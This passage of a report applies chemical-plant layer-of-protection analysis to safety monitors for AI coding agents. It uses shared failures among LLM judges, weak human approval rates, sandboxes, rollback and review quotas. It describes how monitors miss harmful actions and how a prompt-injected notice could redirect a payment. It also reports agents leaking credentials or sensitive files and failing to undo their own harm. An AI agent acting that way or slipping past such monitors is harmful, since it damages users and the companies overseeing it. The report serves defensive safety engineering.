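Other methods work with the original model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) uses signals from inside the model to find unfinished answers that seem more likely to end in the rare failure, and repeatedly shifts sampling toward them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) deals with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. It breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps, so an event with a chance of one in a million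 might become six steps with a chance of one in ten each. It also warns that searching for inputs that trigger the rarest failures often finds none, so the estimate is zero.

These methods could help a vendor measure the random part of a monitor's errors, but they are less useful for the company's main uncertainty, which is what its agents will propose and how users will phrase their requests. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may not hold for another.

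Littlewood and Strigini thought that if nobody could show that a system met its target, its owners should either not deploy it or openly accept a less demanding target. They regarded this choice as a decision about acceptable risk, which technical evidence can't settle. If the invented company's evidence supports a miss rate no lower than 1% for catastrophes, the company should plan for a catastrophe every 2,000 years rather than every 100,000, at an expected cost of $500,000 a year.

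## What else must reduce the risk when the monitor falls short?

Other safeguards must reduce the remaining risk, and for the worst harms the most dependable one is to limit what agents can reach. If the evidence shows only that the invented company's monitor misses no more than 1% of catastrophic proposals, that limit is 50 times its 0.02% target. Cutting either the number of catastrophic proposals that can take effect or the loss from each by a factor of 100 would raise the allowed miss rate to about 2%. Adding a second monitor of the same type, or a developer who must approve every action, would reduce the risk far less, because both tend to miss the same actions as the first monitor.

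### Multiplying the layers

Chemical companies developed layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, in the 1990s to decide whether a plant has enough safeguards. According to AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, an analyst chooses one accident scenario and estimates how often the event that starts it occurs. The analyst then estimates the probability of failure on demand of each safeguard that could stop it, and multiplies:

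harm frequency = *n* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *pₖ*.

For a coding agent, *n* is the number of harmful proposals a year and each *p* is the chance that one layer fails to stop them. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) explains that engineers can also work backwards from the target frequency to how often a remaining safeguard may fail. The invented company tolerates 0.00001 catastrophes a year from 0.05 harmful proposals, so all its layers together may let through 0.02% of those proposals. If the monitor misses 1%, the other layers may miss 2% of what gets past it. If the monitor misses 17%, as auto mode did on real harmful actions, they may miss only about 0.12%.

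Multiplying the failure rates of stacked safeguards can make them look extremely powerful. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion, if their failures are independent. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) calls it "a key unanswered question" whether the layers around an AI agent are independent enough for this to work. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), two of whom were among the originators of LOPA, write in *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* that analysts can't use the method at all if the layers aren't independent, and must use one that models shared causes instead.

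Background conditions can lead to the same mistake. Bridges and colleagues describe a heated water pipe in Houston that loses power once a year. Freezing weather lasts about 2% of the year, so multiplying the two gives one frozen pipe every 50 years. But cold weather causes some power failures, so the true frequency is higher. A software company could make a similar error if its engineers switched the monitor off 1% of the time, because they might do so mostly in emergencies, when agents have access to production systems and everyone is in a hurry.

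The multiplication is still correct for dependent layers if the company measures *p*₂ on the cases the first layer missed, which requires testing the layers together.

### Would human approval be a second layer?

Anthropic's experiment with paid testers allows this kind of test, because the testers and auto mode judged the same dangerous commands.

| | Testers blocked | Testers approved | Total |
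|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Auto mode missed 11.0% of the commands and the testers missed 86.4%. If their misses were independent, about 100 commands (9.5%) would have got past both, but 110 did. The testers blocked 13.6% of all the commands but only 5% of those that auto mode allowed. If every command were a separate case, chance would produce a rate this low less than 1% of the time, although the vendor may have used some commands repeatedly. Some of the commands probably looked harmless to both people and the classifier.

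Requiring both to approve would therefore have cut the miss rate from 11.0% to 10.4%. Full independence would have cut it only to 9.5%, so the overlap matters less than how rarely the testers rejected anything.

### Common-cause failure

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several safeguards. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish the root cause from the coupling factor, which is the shared feature that exposes all the safeguards to that cause. Two pressure sensors may fail together because someone miscalibrated both, or because solids have plugged their shared connection. Other coupling factors include shared software, staff and procedures. Two monitors may have the same base model, similar training data, and the same vague request to assess. If both receive only the text `make migrate`, neither can detect that the command will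 drop three tables.

The usual way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (β) is the share of one component's failures that come from a common cause, and the model assumes that such a cause disables every component. For *k* monitors that each miss a share *m* of harmful proposals, the share that all of them miss is roughly

β × *m* + ((1 − β) × *m*)ᵏ.

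Adding similar monitors shrinks the second term but not the first, so the total can't fall below β × *m*.

The floor appears to be high for language models. Chenglin Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested four language models as judges on 560 actions that a monitor should block. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same action 1.1% of the time, but this happened 5.2% of the time. The formula above then gives a β of about 46%. By comparison, the checklist in IEC 61508 gives values from 0.5% to 5% for the computers in safety systems, and from 1% to 10% for sensors and for equipment such as valves.

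With a β of 46%, judges like these would together miss at least 4.8%, however many the company added. Monitors that each miss 10% could reach the 0.02% target only if β were 0.2% or less, which is below the lowest value on the checklist.

Yang also reports results for larger stacks. In the figures below, an action counts as missed if the judge only referred it to a human.

| Stack | Harmful actions missed by every layer, out of 560 |
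|---|---:|
| Best pair of judges from one company | 35 (6.3%) |
| Three judges from that company | 32 (5.7%) |
| Four judges, one from another company | 19 (3.4%) |
| Text patterns and one judge | 7 to 14 (1.3% to 2.5%) |
| Text patterns and all four judges | 2 (0.4%) |

The fourth judge helped, so the assumption that a common cause disables every monitor is too pessimistic here. But the text patterns helped far more, catching 17 of the 19 actions that all four judges missed. The patterns work by a different mechanism, and they missed the same actions as the judges about as often as expected by chance.

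Yang acknowledges that this doesn't prove independence, because the samples were too small to rule out a moderate link. The patterns also missed 53% of the harmful actions in a set about cloud systems and other areas that the default rules didn't cover, and an attacker who knew the patterns could evade them. A layer's own score can be misleading. Adding rules for cloud systems cut the patterns' miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A company should therefore choose a second layer by testing it on the cases its monitor misses.

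Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even more overlap in models' errors on a different task, judging how pairs of sentences relate. Nine models from seven model families all got the same 51 of 1,000 items wrong, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. By Kohli's measure, the nine models were worth about two independent votes, and adding more models would raise that to no more than about 2.6. People had disagreed about many of the items, so some of the shared errors may be defensible answers. Still, the result is a reason not to expect much from combining similar models from different companies.

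### Which term does each measure change?

The expected loss in a severity band is *n* × *m* × *c*, where *n* is the number of harmful proposals, *m* is the miss rate and *c* is the average loss. A second monitor changes only *m*, the term most affected by mistakes the two monitors share. The company can also reduce *n* and *c*.

| Measure | What it lowers | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions and sandboxes | *n*, counting only proposals that can take effect | The agent has another route to the same systems |
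| Backups, staged changes and rollback | *c* | The harm has spread outside, or nobody notices in time |
| Human review of a few named actions | *m* | Reviewers approve by habit |

### Permissions and sandboxes

An agent that has no access to customer records can't leak them, even if a vague request has misled both the agent and its monitor. Access controls complement a language-model monitor well because they don't depend on interpreting the request. They should follow the principle of least privilege, which gives each component exactly the rights its job requires.

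It is hard to decide what a job requires. Sharma and colleagues describe a user asking an agent to read a landlord's notice and update the rent payment. An attacker may have hidden an instruction in the notice to redirect a different payment. Both changes use the same tool, so a permission that names only the tool allows both. When they tested defences on the correct rent update and three incorrect versions, one defence, Progent, allowed all four, and another, CaMeL, refused even the correct one.

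Tight permissions don't always hinder work, though. Two of the defences tested left almost the same amount of unneeded access open, but the share of ordinary tasks completed was 37 percentage points higher with the slightly tighter one.

Suppose the invented company removes access to its most sensitive systems from 99% of agent sessions. If all sessions were equally likely to produce catastrophic proposals, the number that could take effect would fall from 0.05 to 0.0005 a year. The allowed miss rate would be 0.00001/0.0005, or 2%. However, the sessions that keep their access work with sensitive systems, so they probably produce more than their share of catastrophic proposals. If they produced 30% of them, the number would fall only to 0.015 a year and the allowed miss rate would be 0.07%.

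It would be safer to remove the dangerous ability from every agent. For example, agents could look up customers through a service that returns a few records at a time and has no export function. To gain the full hundredfold reduction, the company must also assume that:

- agents can't get around the restriction, for instance by deploying code that runs with broader rights;
- the proposals that remain are no harder for the monitor to recognise;
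- nobody widens the permissions later to save time.

Chemical plants have had trouble with the last of these. A pressure relief valve stops a vessel from bursting, but it can't work if someone has closed another valve in the same line. Bridges and colleagues report studies in which the relief valve failed 0.1% to 2% of the times it was needed, while workers had mistakenly left the other valve closed 1% to 4% of the time, despite a tag marking it as sealed open. The guideline therefore sets the failure probability of the whole assembly at 10% until a plant shows that its own figure is lower or installs a more reliable arrangement. A sandbox that users can switch off should be treated the same way. If it was off for 1 in 20 catastrophic proposals, it could reduce the frequency of catastrophes by a factor of 20 at most.

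### Rollback and recovery

Some systems can undo an agent's changes, but it matters who decides whether to undo them and when. With Caper, a separate model decides right after a trial run. Wu and colleagues found that Caper's sandbox adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one, so the isolation causes little delay.

YoloFS, a system compared with Caper, shows the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and leaves the agent to undo them. In 102 tasks with hidden harm, the agent undid changes in 66 runs. Of the other 36, 33 ended in harm. An agent evidently can't be relied on to judge whether to reverse its own mistakes. On SABER, the other benchmark, 21.2% of tasks ended in harm with YoloFS and 19.7% with no approval system, a difference small enough to be chance. Undoing file changes didn't help more because it can't take back a credential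 the agent has already sent.

Repairing damage after it has spread is harder still. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (Li, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 50 tasks in which an agent starts from a harmful situation and must fix it. In one, an agent has posted a file of sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. It deletes the message, checks who has access, and shares the file again in the right place. Agents without help recovered poorly. When a model trained on human preferences chose among ten recovery plans, people preferred the result to the unaided agent's in an estimated 67% of comparisons.

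That is a useful improvement, but it can't go into a LOPA calculation because it measures which recovery people preferred, not the share of harms that the agent fully repaired. The tasks also begin after the harm has been detected, and a company may not notice a leak for months. Li and colleagues add that some damage is irreversible and recovery should complement prevention.

#### What a company can't undo

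Rollback can restore the company's own files, databases and settings, but it can't undo the harm once someone else has copied a secret or read a message, a payment has cleared, or a malicious package has run on other people's machines. The company can sometimes limit the consequences, for example by replacing a leaked password to stop further use, but it can't do the same for a customer's leaked medical history.

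Backups would therefore do little to reduce the harm from a leak of all customer records, the example in the catastrophic band. Suppose half of the catastrophic actions the company's agent proposes would leak data and half would destroy it, with the same loss from each. Perfect backups would prevent only the losses from destroyed data, so the monitor's target would relax from 0.02% to 0.04%. Even this improvement assumes that the agent can't delete the backups with the credentials it uses to delete the data, and that someone notices the loss before the last good copy expires.

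To reduce the loss from a leak, the company has to put less data within reach of any one action. It could divide its customer records into 100 separately locked parts, so that one leak would expose 1% of them. If the cost were proportional to the number of records, the loss would fall from $1 billion to $10 million. The monitor could then miss 2% of the actions that would cause a leak, and the expected catastrophic loss would stay at the $10,000 a year the company currently accepts. This assumes that the company is willing to accept a hundred times as many leaks when each costs a hundredth as much, and that no agent can open several parts in turn.

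If cost grew only with the square root of the number of records leaked, leaking 1% of the records would still cost $100 million, and the allowed miss rate would be 0.2%. A pattern like this is plausible because leaks can lead to investigations, lawsuits and lost trust.

Staged changes apply the same idea to outages and faulty updates. If the company releases each update to 1% of its customers first, a harmful update does about a hundredth of the damage, provided the problem shows up before the next stage.

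### Reviewing a few actions by hand

Anthropic still advises reviewing high-stakes production changes by hand. Although people caught little in the experiment, reviewing a few important changes is a different job from answering prompts all day. The testers caught less as they answered more prompts, so reducing the number of prompts is necessary. But even their early catch rate of about 17% is far too low for a reviewer to count as a serious safeguard.

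LOPA has strict rules for counting people as a protection layer. Bridges and colleagues require a company to test and document the human response, and don't let the company count the same work group twice in one scenario. HSE (2016) warns that operators' independence is hard to show because they both control the process and respond when it goes wrong. It is similarly hard to show that a developer is independent if they write a vague request and then approve the agent's action. The reviewer should come from another team and see both the command's text and what it will affect.

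Suppose the invented company requires human review for three kinds of action: exporting customer records, deleting backups and releasing software updates to customers. At $50 each, 250 reviews a year would cost $12,500. If the monitor misses 1% of catastrophic proposals and reviewers catch 90% of those, the reviews would prevent an expected loss of $450,000 a year. They would have to cover every route to these actions, and they wouldn't prevent catastrophes caused by actions that aren't on the list.

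The reviewer would see a real catastrophic proposal at most about once in 20 years, and could easily start approving by habit. The company can prevent this by regularly adding harmless test cases that look dangerous. These should be cases that the monitor has missed. If the reviewer caught 29 out of 29, the company could conclude with 95% confidence that the reviewer misses fewer than 10% of such cases. This result holds only while the testing continues, because the testing may be what keeps the reviewer alert.

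A company shouldn't count a referral to a human as a catch until it has tested its reviewers. In Yang's experiment, one judge referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions for review. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those counted as caught and 9.8% if they didn't. If human reviewers caught only 13.6% of the referred actions, as the testers did with dangerous commands, the judge and reviewers together would miss 8.7% of the harmful actions.

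### How far the target can move

The next table compares what these measures would do to the monitor's 0.02% target, each under the assumptions above.

| Measure | Reduction in expected loss | Allowed miss rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviewers as inattentive as the testers | 1.05 times | 0.021% |
| Perfect backups, if half of catastrophes are leaks | 2 times | 0.04% |
| Reviewers who catch 90% of what the monitor misses | 10 times | 0.2% |
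| Access limits that stop 99% of catastrophic proposals | 100 times | 2% |
| Records split so that each leak costs 1% as much, if all catastrophes are leaks | 100 times | 2% |

The company could combine two measures to get the whole reduction. If access limits stopped 90% of catastrophic proposals and splitting the records cut the loss from the rest tenfold, the target would also be 2%. Two moderate measures are probably easier to achieve than one that has to work 99% of the time, but their effects multiply only if the split still holds when the access limits fail, and a stolen administrator account could defeat both.

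The table also shows how easily a company could convince itself that its risk is acceptable. Bridges and colleagues often see analysts "cook" the numbers when a calculated frequency is too high by adding factors, many of which don't apply to the scenario. For a leak, someone might add a one-in-ten chance that anybody finds the exposed file. The company should leave out any factor it can't check or can't keep true as its systems change.

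Near misses are the best source of real evidence. Bridges and colleagues say that plants should report 20 to 100 near misses for every accident that causes a loss, but that in practice plants report about two. Whenever the sandbox or a reviewer stops an action that the monitor allowed, the company should record it and find out why the monitor allowed it. The same record should include harms that get past both the monitor and this second layer, because the company needs both counts to estimate how often the second layer fails after the monitor does.
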